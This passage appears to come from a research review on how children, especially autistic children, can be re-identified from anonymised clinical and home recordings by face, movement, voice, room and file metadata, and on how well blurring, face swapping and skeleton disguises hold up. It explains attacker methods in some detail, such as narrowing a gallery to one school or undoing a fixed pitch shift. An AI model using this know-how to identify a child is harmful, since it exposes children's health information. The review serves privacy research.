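All these rates describe comparisons between two pictures. Someone who finds an anonymous clip and has no idea who the child is must instead compare it with every face in a collection, called a gallery. The size of the gallery then determines how many false matches to expect:

expected false matches = number of other children in the gallery × false accept rate

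At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a search of a school of 500 children produces about 0.5 false matches on average, and a search of 10,000 children produces about 10. The next table also gives estimates of how many matches would be correct, based on the overall true accept rates from Singh and colleagues. These estimates hold if the gallery contains one picture of each child, including the child in the clip, and every comparison has the same error rates.

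| Children in the gallery | False accept rate | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a class) | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 500 (a school) | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| 500 (a school) | 0.01% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.82 | 1 | 45% |

Recognition may be harder in real galleries. A primary school contains siblings and many children of the same age, who are likely to resemble one another more than randomly chosen children do. The child in the clip may also be missing from the gallery. A search of 10,000 children would then still return about ten names, all of them wrong.

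An attacker can still identify a child when a search returns ten false matches along with the correct one. They can look through eleven faces in a minute, starting with the highest score and discarding children of the wrong age. A video also provides many frames, so the attacker can search with the clearest.

People who already know a child, or who have a short list of candidates, can identify the child most easily. A neighbour, relative or teacher who suspects that a clip shows a particular girl only has to compare it with her, and may recognise her without software. A school can search its own register. A stranger with a huge collection of pictures from the web has the hardest task and usually needs another clue to shorten the list. Removing names from a research recording therefore gives the least protection against the people whose opinion of the child may matter most in daily life.

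### Why movement identifies people

Skeleton data hides the face but keeps information about a person's body proportions and style of movement. The distances between joints show proportions, such as the length of the forearm compared with the upper arm. Changes in the joint positions show style, such as how fast the person reaches, how far they swing their arms and how they shift their weight. People can also use such cues to recognise each other. In a 1977 experiment with six participants, people watching only eight moving points on a body identified their friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

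*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in using software to identify people by their movements. The 55,541 people studied played Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players cut flying blocks in time to music. The headset and two hand controllers recorded the position and angle of each player's head and hands. The researchers trained the software on about five minutes of movement per player, then tested it on other sessions, nearly always from different days.

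The software picked the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.3% of cases when given 100 seconds of movement, 73.2% when given 10 seconds, and 48.5% when given 2 seconds.

Body size explains part of this result. The eight most useful measurements mostly reflected the player's height and arm length. Together they carried about 12 bits of information, equivalent to 12 yes-or-no answers, which is enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹² = 4,096). Most of the rest came from how players moved. Measurements of movement supplied 73.9% of the information the software used, fixed physical measurements 22.9% and details of the game 3.2%. Experienced players were also easier to identify, probably because practice had made their movements more consistent.

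The test conditions made identification easier, because everyone played the same game, the sensors were precise, and the software had a labelled sample from every person it had to identify. To identify a child from an anonymous stick figure, someone would first need a named recording of that child's movements. Such recordings may not be rare, however, since anyone can extract a stick figure from an ordinary video of a named child.

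Later studies used less uniform activities. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied 183 people who met in virtual reality once a week for an eight-week course, mostly to talk and build things. The software identified everyone when it was trained and tested on different parts of the same sessions, with about five minutes of test data from each of eight sessions. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it identified 49.2% of people from about five minutes of movement and 77.6% from two sessions of about 25 minutes.

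A longer gap between recordings therefore makes people harder to recognise by movement, as it does by face. Miller and colleagues also trained the software on one week and tested it on another. When the weeks were one week apart, the software had an 86% chance of ranking the right person above a randomly chosen other participant, and when they were seven weeks apart, the chance fell to 74%. Short samples from several sessions identified people better than long samples from a few, which suggests that a family's many brief clips could be more revealing than one long recording.

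A change of activity makes identification harder but does not prevent it. Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, cite an experiment in which software identified people across five different games with 78.5% accuracy. In their own tests, 71 people played different chapters of an adventure game on two days, and the software was trained on the first day's data and tested on the second's. Results improved with longer samples.

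### From headsets to ordinary video

A headset measures movement more precisely than a phone camera across a room, so the virtual-reality results do not apply directly to phone video. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from headsets and similar devices. Only 3 of the 62 papers on attacks used whole-body movement, which skeleton data from video normally contains.

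Results for whole bodies vary widely. *MIRAGE* cites a study of 40 people in which undisguised joint positions were enough to identify the person in about 80% of recordings, where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. In *StablePrivacy* (2026), software that recognises people by their gait, or way of walking, was right only 22% to 25% of the time on undisguised video of pedestrians. That software relied on the outline of the body and had no extra training on those videos, so a purpose-built system might do better. Still, this result is a reason not to expect 94% accuracy from any clip of a person walking.

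The size of the group also matters. Ibragimov and colleagues found that studies of defences used from 4 to 56,082 people, with a median of 61. They point out that 50% accuracy is chance with two candidates but an extraordinary result with 55,000. A small study can therefore look more alarming than a large one even if its software is much weaker.

People can also be identified by movements other than walking. In *Person Identification from Contextual Motion*, Kviatkovsky, Rivlin and Shimshoni (2026) identified people from skeleton data of everyday actions, and found that combining several kinds of action made the software considerably more accurate. They also recorded 22 people trying to intercept moving objects on a screen. There were 15 of these cues, and the system chose each new one to reveal as much as possible about the person's identity.

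An autism assessment also uses cues, such as a parent clapping for the child to copy or rolling a ball. Because every child in the study responds to roughly the same prompts, their behaviour can be compared for diagnosis, and their personal styles may be easier to compare too. None of these recognition studies tested this with clinical recordings.

Some researchers regard identification from stick figures as good for privacy. Kviatkovsky and colleagues write that skeleton data can replace video "without compromising privacy", and *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) makes a similar case for linking people across videos by their skeletons alone. In both papers, privacy means that nobody sees what the person looks like, which is a real benefit in a changing room, for example. But a parent who agrees to share a stick figure because it is anonymous has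 been promised that it can't be used to identify their child, and these systems show that this may be false.

### What growth might do to a movement signature

Only one of these movement studies provides identification results for children. In *Gait recognition for children over a longer period*, Derawi, Balisane and colleagues (2011) measured how a group of children walked and repeated the measurements six months later. Recordings from the two dates were significantly less alike than recordings from the same date. Recognition also improved with the children's age.

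Researchers disagree about when a child's walk stabilises. Derawi and colleagues support an earlier suggestion that it does not do so before the age of 11. *Understanding Person Identification through Gait* (2022) cites studies in which the main features of an adult walk appear by the age of five. Both could be right, because a five-year-old's walk may broadly resemble an adult's but still change too much from month to month for reliable recognition.

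Growth would also make the simplest clues less reliable. Height and arm length were the most useful single measurements in the Beat Saber study, and a young child can grow several centimetres in a year. Proportions change more slowly, so software that compares limb lengths with one another might keep working for longer. Recognition becomes less accurate over time even for adults. Frizzo and colleagues cite a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and suggest collecting new samples about every nine months.

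A young child's movements therefore probably stop identifying them sooner than an adult's would, but none of these experiments shows how soon. Someone could still link two recordings made in the same week, such as a clinic's skeleton data and a nursery's video. In the 2022 gait study, removing body parts or reducing the detail of the recording had little effect on identification. An autistic child with a distinctive repetitive movement might be especially easy to recognise, but these studies did not test that.

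### Voices

Software matches voices in much the same way as faces, by turning each recording into an embedding and comparing the embeddings. Systems trained on adults do badly with young children. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (2025), one such system had an equal error rate of 0.8% on adults but 30.65% on kindergarten children. A system trained on children's speech had a rate of 8.9% on kindergarten children and 3.2% on tenth-grade pupils.

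Those tests compared recordings from the same school year. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed eight children from first to fourth grade and recorded them once a year doing tasks that speech therapists commonly use. The best system had an equal error rate of 13.8% on recordings from the same year and 28.7% on recordings from different years. At a 28.7% error rate, searching a school of 500 for one child's voice would produce more than 140 false matches. Eight children are too few for a precise estimate, but a young child's voice seems to identify them much less reliably over the long term than their face does.

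The other voices in the recording may be more revealing than the child's. A parent's voice changes far less over a few years, and the 0.8% error rate for adults suggests that software could match it to a named video elsewhere, though noise and distance from the microphone would make this harder at home. Several autism tests also require an adult to call the child by name, so the soundtrack may include the name that researchers removed from the file, and a transcript keeps it even after someone deletes the sound.

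### Clothes, rooms, places and files

Software that follows a person from one camera to another depends mostly on appearance other than the face, and *StablePrivacy* notes that it relies largely on clothing, colour and texture. This works well within a day but fails when the person changes clothes, so some researchers have turned to skeletons. A school uniform makes pupils harder to tell apart by their clothes, but its badge shows which school to search. In the earlier example, knowing the school would cut the gallery from 10,000 children to 500 and the expected false matches from 10 to 0.5.

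A person's position in a room can help identify them even in data that contains no images. Nair and colleagues used separate sessions for training and testing partly because their software might otherwise have learned where a player stood in the room. Frizzo and colleagues removed each player's absolute position for a similar reason. These researchers wanted a fair test of movement, but an attacker could use position as an extra clue. Skeleton data from a home video can contain the same clue if the camera always stands on the same shelf and the child always plays in the same corner.

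If a video shows the room, a distinctive sofa or the view from a window could link an anonymous clip to a named photograph of the same home, whatever the child's age when each was taken. General vision-language models can also guess where everyday video was filmed, as Zhang and colleagues asked them to do with social media posts. Even a rough guess helps identify the child, because knowing the town rules out most candidates.

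Other data in a video or motion file can also help identify a person. The Beat Saber recordings included the make of the headset, the software version and the player's chosen height setting, all of which Nair and colleagues left out to test movement alone. Miller and colleagues converted their recordings to a single frame rate because each device ran at a slightly different speed, which the software could have used as a clue. The location stamp on a phone video can reveal even more. If it points to a family's house, an attacker can look up the address without matching a face, voice or movement.

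## Disguise experiments: blurring, face swapping and movement-only data

Disguising a recording means altering it so that the people in it are harder to recognise, while keeping enough detail for a clinician or a program to work with. A full test of a disguise measures both how well the altered recording still serves its purpose and how often somebody can still identify the people in it. Five of the studies below disguised recordings of children, but only one, on face swapping, measured identification.

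How well a disguise works depends on what the attacker knows. A passive attacker runs ordinary recognition software on the disguised recording. An adaptive attacker knows the disguising method, applies it to recordings of known people, and trains recognition software on the results. Adaptive attackers are realistic because many disguising tools are free to download. *MIRAGE* cites a 2024 analysis which found that researchers testing face and gait disguises often overstate the protection by assuming the attacker is unaware of the disguise.

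### Blurring the face

In the infant movement assessment described earlier, assessors look for fidgety movements, a pattern that typically developing babies show from about the third to the fifth month. Marschik and colleagues asked whether assessors can still see the pattern when the baby's face is blurred. Their software found the eyes, nose and ears in each frame and placed a blurred ellipse over the eyes and nose. It left the mouth visible and added random noise to the blurred area to make the face harder to reconstruct.

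Two experienced assessors had already rated 2,800 five-second clips of 51 babies whose faces were visible. Eight months later, they rated 840 of the clips again with the faces blurred. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. Each assessor's new ratings agreed closely with the old ones (0.95 and 0.91). The assessors agreed less well with each other on the first 280 blurred clips (0.78) than on the last 280 (0.99), so they may have needed practice.

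The blur did remove information that assessors needed. They have to set aside clips in which a baby is crying, drowsy or distracted, because these states change how the baby moves, and they judge the baby's state partly from the face. One assessor set aside 249 clips with the faces visible and 188 with them blurred, but only 123 clips were set aside both times. Marschik and colleagues conclude that hospitals should remove unsuitable clips before they blur the rest.

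The same study also tested software, but on the original recordings rather than blurred video. The researchers extracted the babies' joint positions and compared classifiers with and without the five points on the head. The best version was right 88.2% of the time with the head points and 87.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Software therefore doesn't seem to need the head to detect fidgety movements, but the study doesn't show whether it can find a baby's joints in blurred video. All 51 babies were developing typically, so the study could not show whether assessors would still spot an impaired baby. The researchers also did not try to identify the babies.

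Bajpai and Aravamuthan (2026), in *SecurePose*, ran joint-tracking software on blurred videos, a step that the infant study had avoided. The videos showed 116 patients with cerebral palsy, aged 10 to 20, walking down a clinic corridor towards a handheld iPad. Blurring shifted the estimated position of the middle of the head by an average of 14 pixels in a picture 640 pixels wide. The upper chest shifted by 8 pixels and the middle of the pelvis by 3. The software sometimes confused left with right, or attached one person's joints to somebody else.

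Their free tool, SecurePose, therefore extracts the joint positions before blurring the face. This solves the clinical problem but creates a second file from which someone could try to re-identify the patient. A hospital that shares both outputs gives the recipient a blurred video and an accurate stick figure from the original recording. The tool can also attach clinic notes and demographic details to the video, and those may identify a patient on their own. The researchers measured how completely SecurePose covered faces but never attempted re-identification.

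### Frames that the software misses

Software has to find a face before it can blur it. SecurePose looks for the body as well as the face. It estimates the centre of the face from points on the head, and its size as a third of the distance from the neck to the pelvis. SecurePose found 99.0% of the faces in the walking videos, while six ordinary face detectors, which look only for facial features, found between 28% and 59%.

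For this figure, a face counted as found if the blurred box and the true face overlapped by at least half of their combined area, so part of the face could still show. SecurePose also has a setting that blurs only the patient, whom it takes to be the person nearest the middle of the picture. In one of the 116 videos, it chose a caregiver instead. A person reviewed and corrected the results. Including that check, the whole job took 83 minutes, compared with 930 minutes by hand.

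A person walking towards a camera is an easy case. In *MedVidDeID*, Mopidevi, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested their tool on about ten hours of acted clinic visits, in which people lay down, sat up, turned away and appeared in mirrors. The tool blurred faces and altered voices, and reviewers then watched the results. Only half of the 40 recordings passed the first review, and about 7.3% of all frames needed correction by hand. At that rate, the invented father's two-minute clip would have about 260 faulty frames, or nearly nine seconds of video. An attacker needs only one clear frame to run a face search, so a recording can still identify the child even if more than 90% of its frames are blurred.

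The researchers hoped that software could take over the reviewer's job, so they ran a second face detector over part of the disguised material. They assumed that any face it found would be one the first program had missed. The second detector caught only about 3% of the frames that still showed a face (its recall), and only about 3% of the frames it flagged did show one (its precision). Both programs came from the YOLO family of detectors, so they may have struggled with the same half-hidden or fast-moving faces.

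Blurring the whole picture and drawing stick figures on top worked much better, and 97.5% of recordings passed the first review. Fifteen minutes of video took 49 minutes to process and check, compared with 100 minutes when the tool blurred only faces and 137 minutes entirely by hand. But the blur hid the rest of the picture, including toys on the floor and facial expressions. A pass meant only that a reviewer saw and heard nothing identifying. The researchers did not run recognition software on the finished recordings, and the stick figures still showed each person's movements.

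To remove identifying words from the sound, the tool transcribed the speech, searched the transcript for names, places and dates, and replaced them in the soundtrack with a tone. It missed about one identifying word for every 584 words processed. The transcription software got 18.4% of words wrong, and the tool may not remove a name that was transcribed incorrectly. Adults call the child by name several times in an autism assessment, and missing just one of these could reveal the child's name.

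### Masks and disguised voices in home videos

A research group at Stanford University wanted to pay strangers on the internet to score home videos for signs of autism, which raised a privacy problem. In the first of two studies, *Crowdsourced privacy-preserved feature tagging of short home videos* (Washington, Tariq and colleagues, 2021), the group covered each child's face with a red box and lowered the pitch of the sound. Workers who had passed a screening test watched 50 short videos, half of them of autistic children, and answered multiple-choice questions about each child's behaviour. A classifier then used the answers to five or ten of the questions to label each child as autistic or not.

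In the five-question version, the classifier flagged 24 of the 25 autistic children both before and after the disguise. But the number of other children it wrongly flagged rose from none to 5 of 25, so its specificity fell from 100% to 80%. In the ten-question version, wrong flags rose from 4 to 10 of 25.

The paper emphasises that sensitivity was maintained in the disguised videos, which is true when the researchers used the average or the middle of the three workers' answers to each question. When they used the most common answer instead, the five-question version flagged 22 autistic children in the original videos and 20 in the disguised ones. The estimates of all these changes are imprecise because each group had only 25 children. The workers also disagreed with each other more often about the disguised videos.

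The researchers watched the disguised videos and cut out the parts where the red box had slipped, so that every face would be completely covered. They did not test whether anyone could identify the children. The voice disguise looks especially weak against someone who knows about it. It lowered the pitch of every recording by the same ratio, so an attacker could raise the pitch by that ratio and recover something close to the original voices. The disguise also left all the words intact, including any names.

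A box over the face doesn't hide the family's living room, so the group then disguised the whole picture. In *Crowd annotations can approximate clinical autism impressions from short home videos*, Washington, Chrisman and colleagues (2022) tried three methods on 60 videos, half of them of autistic children. Pixelation shrank each frame to 32 by 32 pixels and stretched it back to full size. Gaussian blurring used a filter a quarter of the frame's width and height. Dense optical flow showed only motion, with colour for direction and brightness for speed.

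| Version of the 60 videos | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Pixelation | 85.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Optical flow | 85.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Blurring | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The disguises led to only three or four more mistakes in 60 videos, too few to rank the methods. In a smaller test on other videos, the strongest blur gave the same accuracy as the weakest, 92.9%. This is less surprising given that the researchers altered the pictures but not the sound. Four of the nine behaviours that the classifier used concerned speech, such as echoing other people's words, so workers could answer those questions without seeing the video.

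The intact soundtrack also weakens the claim to privacy. Adult voices are fairly easy to match, so a parent who speaks in the video may be identifiable however thoroughly the room is blurred. The researchers ranked the methods by how much a viewer could make out, and rated optical flow the most private and pixelation the least. They didn't test the ranking with an attack, and optical flow preserves the movement that recognition software can use. One of the researchers founded Cognoa, which develops digital health products for children.

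### Swapping the face

Blurring a child's face hides gaze and expression, which both matter in an autism assessment. Face swapping, the technique behind deepfakes, is meant to preserve both. Software is trained to redraw one person's expressions and head movements with another person's features. *Practical Digital Disguises* (Wilson, Shic and colleagues, 2022) applied face swapping to recordings of 22 autism assessments of children aged 5 to 16. Each recording was about an hour long and filmed from the corner of the room.

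The children spun in their chairs and ran about, and in four example sessions the automatic detector found the child's face in 54% to 95% of the frames that contained it. A person then spent 20 to 60 minutes per session marking the faces it had missed. The system replaced only the child's face. The researchers suggest that a hospital could also blur the clinician and any parent in the room, because a recognisable mother makes the child easy to identify even with a new face.

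To test privacy, the researchers took five clear frames of each of the 22 children to make a reference set of 110 pictures. They used three standard recognition programs to find the closest picture to each face in the recordings. Guessing would pick the right child about 4.5% of the time.

| Recognition program | Original face | Swapped face | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 39.3% | 16.0% | 0% |
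| DeepFace | 69.2% | 28.0% | 0.05% |
| ArcFace | 63.0% | 18.5% | 0% |

Face swapping clearly helped against an attacker who trusts the top result, but much less against one who looks through a list. With ArcFace, the ten closest pictures included the right child 78% of the time for original faces and 74% for swapped ones, compared with about 38% for random ranking. As with the face searches in the previous section, a neighbour or teacher who can recognise the child in a short list gets around much of the protection.

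The reference pictures came from the recordings themselves, which makes matching easier than it would be with a family photograph from another day. The attack also had only 22 candidates to choose from. On a standard set of test videos with 1,000 candidates, the same programs put the right person first for fewer than 4% of swapped faces. But the attackers were all passive, and a more active one might do better, since none of them trained on swapped faces or used the child's body, clothes or voice. The zeros for strong blurring have the same weakness, because the programs failed mainly by not finding a face. Wilson and colleagues cite recognition models that other researchers built to defeat blurring.

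The swap preserved behaviour less well than a clinician would need. The researchers used software to sort each child's gaze into nine directions, before and after the swap. The software could detect a direction in 54% of the swapped faces that were large enough, and that direction matched the original 69% of the time. Expression stayed the same in only 41% of frames. The software most often labelled the original faces as sad and the swapped ones as happy. It may also have misread the originals, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the swap.

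Even weak blurring destroyed all the gaze information, so face swapping was still better. But viewers can see that a face has been blurred, while swapping may introduce errors they don't notice. In many frames where the software couldn't read the original gaze, it could read one after the swap, and the researchers suspect that the method had inserted an average gaze direction. A clinician watching the swapped video could see a child make eye contact that never happened.

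The table below sets the five studies of children side by side.

| Study | Disguise | Recordings | Effect on usefulness | Re-identification test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marschik and colleagues | Blur over eyes and nose | 840 clips from a study of 51 babies | Assessors still recognised the movements but misjudged the babies' state | None |
| Bajpai and Aravamuthan | Blur over the whole face | 116 patients aged 10–20 | Joint positions less accurate if extracted after blurring | None |
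| Washington and colleagues, 2021 | Red box and lower pitch | 50 home videos | Specificity fell from 100% to 80% in the five-question version | None |
| Washington and colleagues, 2022 | Pixelation, optical flow or blur | 60 home videos | Accuracy fell from 90% to 83–85% | None |
| Wilson and colleagues | Swapped face | 22 assessments | Gaze and expression often changed | Passive attackers only |

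### Rebuilding a masked face

A partial mask leaves some of the face visible, and an attacker can use those features to try to reconstruct the rest. Doctors have put black bars over patients' eyes in photographs since the middle of the twentieth century, and Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, tested how well this practice withstands image-generating software. They replaced parts of each face in 10,000 computer-generated portraits with random noise, using 14 different masks as well as one that covered the whole face. A freely available image model then filled in the masked area to produce a plausible face, and an open-source recognition program compared each rebuilt portrait with the original.

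When the mask covered only the eyes, 98.9% of the rebuilt faces matched. Covering any other single feature gave much the same result. Masks over three features lowered the rate to between 47% and 71%, and a mask over the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth lowered it to 33.9%. Larger masks reduced it little further, even one that covered nearly twice the area. Which features a mask covers therefore matters more than how much of the face it hides.

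The image model has no access to the hidden eyes, so it generates a pair that suits the rest of the face. The recognition program then probably relies on the parts that the bar did not cover. The experiment is stronger evidence that an eye bar hides too little than that software can recover the hidden eyes.

The design also made matching unusually easy. Each rebuilt face was compared with the photograph it came from, which had the same lighting, angle and expression, whereas a real attacker would have a different picture of the person. The portraits were synthetic and mostly faced the camera. The researchers excluded about 1,300 of them because the rebuilding had failed for at least one mask, and analysed the other 8,702. They did not compare the rebuilt faces with any other portraits, so there is no false accept rate to compare with the 33.9%, and some of those matches may have occurred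 because the program counts loose resemblances as matches.

Other choices also made the attack weaker than it could have been. The image model dates from 2023 and had no special training for this task. An attacker with a video would have many frames from different angles instead of one portrait. The ellipse that Marschik and colleagues used covers the eyes and nose but leaves the mouth visible, so it falls between the single-feature and three-feature masks. We don't know how well a similar attack would work on babies, whose faces are already harder to match.

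### Disguising a stick figure

Converting video to skeleton data removes the whole picture but keeps the body proportions and movements that can identify a person. *MIRAGE* describes a method for disguising the skeleton data as well.

The method works on one frame at a time. A neural network looks at the stick figure's movements so far and calculates a shift for every joint. It then releases a new figure:

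released position = true position + β × shift

Here β sets the size of the shift, from 0 to 1, and the main results use the full shift (β = 1). The network is trained against classifiers that identify the person. It is penalised when they succeed, and also when other classifiers can no longer recognise what the person is doing. The trained network moves each joint by about 21 centimetres on average, with the smallest shifts along the spine and the largest in the legs.

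The main test used laboratory recordings of 40 people performing 49 actions. The attacker had labelled recordings of all 40 from other camera angles and had to identify the person in each new clip, so random guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. The next table compares this method with two others, using the same type of classifier throughout. The columns headed "retrained" give the results when the attacker, or the honest user, trains the classifier on disguised data.

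| Disguise | People identified, passive attacker | People identified, retrained attacker | Actions recognised, existing software | Actions recognised, retrained software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | – | 89.1% | – |
| Earlier method that treats each frame separately | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| *MIRAGE* | 10.4% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 83.9% |
| Movement transferred to another person's skeleton | 22.1% | 12.2% | 75.8% | 55.4% |

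The new disguise looks very effective against a passive attacker, cutting identification from 75.4% to 10.4%. An attacker who retrains raises it to 43.4%. The strongest adaptive attacker, which used a different type of classifier and longer training, identified 49.3% of disguised clips, compared with 72.8% of undisguised clips for the same type of classifier. The paper attributes the gap between passive and retrained attackers to the disguise altering traces of identity in a consistent way, which confuses ordinary software but can be learned by software trained on enough examples. The paper concludes that nobody should describe the method as anonymisation to the people recorded.

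Disguised data is more useful if the recipient can also retrain its software. A laboratory that trained new software on the disguised data would recognise 83.9% of actions, about five percentage points fewer than before the disguise. A hospital that ran its existing software on the disguised figures would recognise only 37.0%. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the hospital's rate to 77.7%, but an attacker who retrains then identifies 59.6% of clips.

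Transferring the movement to another person's skeleton removes the original body proportions and gives the strongest protection against a retrained attacker, which succeeded 12.2% of the time. Unexpectedly, the attacker did better without retraining, at 22.1%. A sensible attacker would try both, so the higher figure is the fairer measure of the risk. This method also needs a second person's skeleton and the complete clip before it can start.

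The averages hide large differences between people. Passive attackers named the median person correctly in at most 2.2% of clips, but one classifier named one person correctly in 43.9%. The same two people were the easiest to identify for seven of the twelve classifiers. Something about their movement or build seems to have survived the disguise. A child with an unusual gait or a distinctive repetitive movement might also be easy to identify, though the experiment did not test this.

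The method still leaked identity in larger groups. With 106 people, retrained attackers identified 36.5% of disguised clips, down from 67.6% of the originals. With 100 people in another dataset, they identified 17.8%, down from 45.6%. In all these tests, the person was one of a known group and the attacker already had recordings of everyone in it. A school with cameras is more likely to meet these conditions than a stranger on the internet.

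The 21-centimetre shift could be a problem for clinical use, because judging whether a toddler's hand movement is unusual or a baby's movements are fidgety takes finer detail than recognising which of 49 actions somebody is performing. Software might still recognise a wave after a shift that large, but a clinician could lose the detail they need. The paper doesn't test diagnosis, and it explicitly leaves out whether an attacker could infer health conditions from the disguised figures.

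### Replacing the whole person

Video of a convincing but invented person would be more pleasant to work with than a stick figure. *StablePrivacy* uses an image-generating model to repaint everyone in a video. The software covers each person with heavy noise, then generates a new body in the same pose. It uses a record of the previous frame to keep the invented person's appearance steady, which older tools that treat every frame separately fail to do.

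The disguise removes the face, the hair and most of the surface detail. It deliberately keeps the pose and leaves the background unchanged, so a home video would still show the family's sofa. It also keeps the type and colour of the person's clothing, because the software borrows features from a slightly noisy copy of the original to make the new person fit the scene. Leaving out this step improves privacy but roughly halves the videos' usefulness for training software to recognise people across cameras, from 40.5 to 21.1 on a 100-point scale.

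Because the new person moves exactly as the old one did, the researchers also tested gait recognition. The disguise halved the rate at which gait software ranked the right person first. People disguised with DeepPrivacy2, an older tool that also repaints the whole body, were easier to identify by gait. The researchers warn that the usual privacy tests rely on clothing and texture and miss gait, so a full-body disguise can score well even when the person's gait still partly reveals who they are.

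### The signs that have to stay

All these experiments count a disguise as useful if the recipient can still see the behaviour. The Stanford studies measured usefulness by how accurately a classifier could tell autistic children from others. After optical flow had removed all faces, clothing and furniture, the classifier still flagged 90% of the autistic children. The researchers count that as a success, but a parent who worries about what the video reveals could read the same figure as a measure of how much of the child's health information is still in the file.

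Skeleton data has the same property, which is why the Geneva system described earlier could detect autism from stick figures alone. In the cerebral palsy videos, the doctor wants to examine the patient's gait, which blurring the face does not change.

Defenders of disguise can fairly say that it is meant to keep a diagnosis separate from a name, not to hide the condition. It does this reasonably well against a stranger who has no other recordings of the child, but not when a school or relative already knows whose video it is.

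Researchers could also try to hide the condition. In principle, a network like the one in *MIRAGE* could learn to defeat classifiers that detect autism instead of classifiers that identify people. That might suit a system that only counts the children in a room, because counting doesn't depend on how they move. Some clinical tasks also don't need data from the whole body, and the software in the infant study worked without the head. But if a hospital wants to know whether a girl turned when her father called, the recording has to show whether she did, and anyone else who obtains it can check for the same thing.

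## Case reports: children's images taken from the web for autism datasets

Researchers can obtain pictures of autistic children without going through a clinic, because many families have put some online. Since 2013, several people have gathered such pictures from the web into datasets for training software. One dataset consists of home videos, which researchers still use with little objection. Another consists of photographs of faces, and in late 2025 publishers began retracting the papers based on it. These case reports describe what people did with the images and how institutions reacted, but not how often such collecting happens. None of them describes a particular child who came to harm.

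### The Self-Stimulatory Behaviour Dataset

Many autistic people flap their hands, rock or spin, movements known as self-stimulatory behaviour, or stimming. *Self-Stimulatory Behaviours in the Wild for Autism Diagnosis* (Rajagopalan, Dhall and Goecke, 2013) presents a dataset of 75 videos of children stimming, which the researchers collected from public websites where parents and carers had posted them. There are 25 videos each of arm flapping, head banging and spinning, lasting 90 seconds on average. The researchers wanted recordings from everyday life, and to their knowledge nobody had published such a collection before.

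An early version of *Classification of Abnormal Hand Movement for Aiding in Autism Detection* (Lakkapragada et al., 2021) describes the dataset as a list of 75 YouTube addresses, with the seconds at which each behaviour starts and stops. Because the dataset does not contain the videos themselves, nobody can use it to download a video that a parent has deleted, which gives families some control. But each address also leads to the account that posted the video, and often to the family's other videos. If a parent posted under their own name, a stranger can identify the child without face recognition.

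*Language-Assisted Deep Learning for Autistic Behaviors Recognition* (2022) reports that only 59 of the 75 videos could still be downloaded. It also reports that 89 videos were left in a later YouTube collection, the Expanded Stereotype Behavior Dataset. The paper gives that dataset's original size as 99 videos, although the counts for its four categories add up to 109.

The paper attributes these losses to "poor maintenance". It doesn't say who took the videos down, and YouTube may have removed some of them. But if a parent deleted a video or made it private, the family has withdrawn it from the dataset, though only partly, because anyone who downloaded it earlier may still have a copy.

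### Later collections from YouTube

Cook, Mandal and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Screening of Typical and Atypical Behaviors in Children With Autism*, cut 68 clips of 3 to 12 seconds from YouTube videos of children aged about 3 to 12. They labelled 35 clips atypical and 33 typical, relying partly on the uploaders' captions and descriptions. One illustration in the paper masks a child's face "for anonymity", but the database includes the original links and frame numbers, so readers can watch the children unmasked.

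Lokegaonkar, Jaisankar and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours*, added 35 videos to the original 75. They found the new videos through YouTube searches such as "Headbanging autism actions in children", and specialists at an autism centre in Bengaluru marked the behaviours. The paper does not mention consent or ethics review. The researchers also tried a model that failed on children who had not appeared in its training videos. It may have learned the appearance of particular children instead of the appearance of stimming, which would make it partly a system for recognising individual children.

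Khan and Foroosh (2025), in *Towards Safe Self-Stimulatory Behaviors in Autistic Children*, sorted existing public videos into helpful and harmful stimming. They want software to alert a carer when a child might get hurt. The purpose is kind, but this is a further secondary use of the videos. A clip that a parent posted for other people to watch can now carry a judgement that the child's behaviour is harmful.

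Researchers were still using the 2013 videos in 2026. In March, *Deep learning based approach for Behavior classification* described the dataset as "freely accessible". In July, Mondal and Washington (2026) wrote in *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* that parents or carers had "consented to post" the recordings on the internet and that the study needed no approval from a review board. The study may well have been exempt under the rules for research on public material. But a parent who agrees to post a video has not agreed to its use in a dataset about autism, and the exemption meant that nobody had to ask parents about that use.

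This reuse has produced modest scientific results. Mondal and Washington report 98.75% accuracy at detecting hand flapping, but the same row of results shows that the software missed a quarter of the flapping. The two figures can't both be right if about half the test examples showed flapping, as their other results imply. Their best result at telling the three movements apart was 48.8%, compared with 76.3% for earlier software they cite.

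The meaning of the labels has also changed. The 2013 labels describe movements that any viewer can check, such as flapping and spinning. Children who are not autistic also make these movements, but the March 2026 paper describes the videos as "gathered from autistic children". Software developers therefore use the videos as examples of autism, whether or not anyone ever diagnosed the children.

### A collection of children's faces

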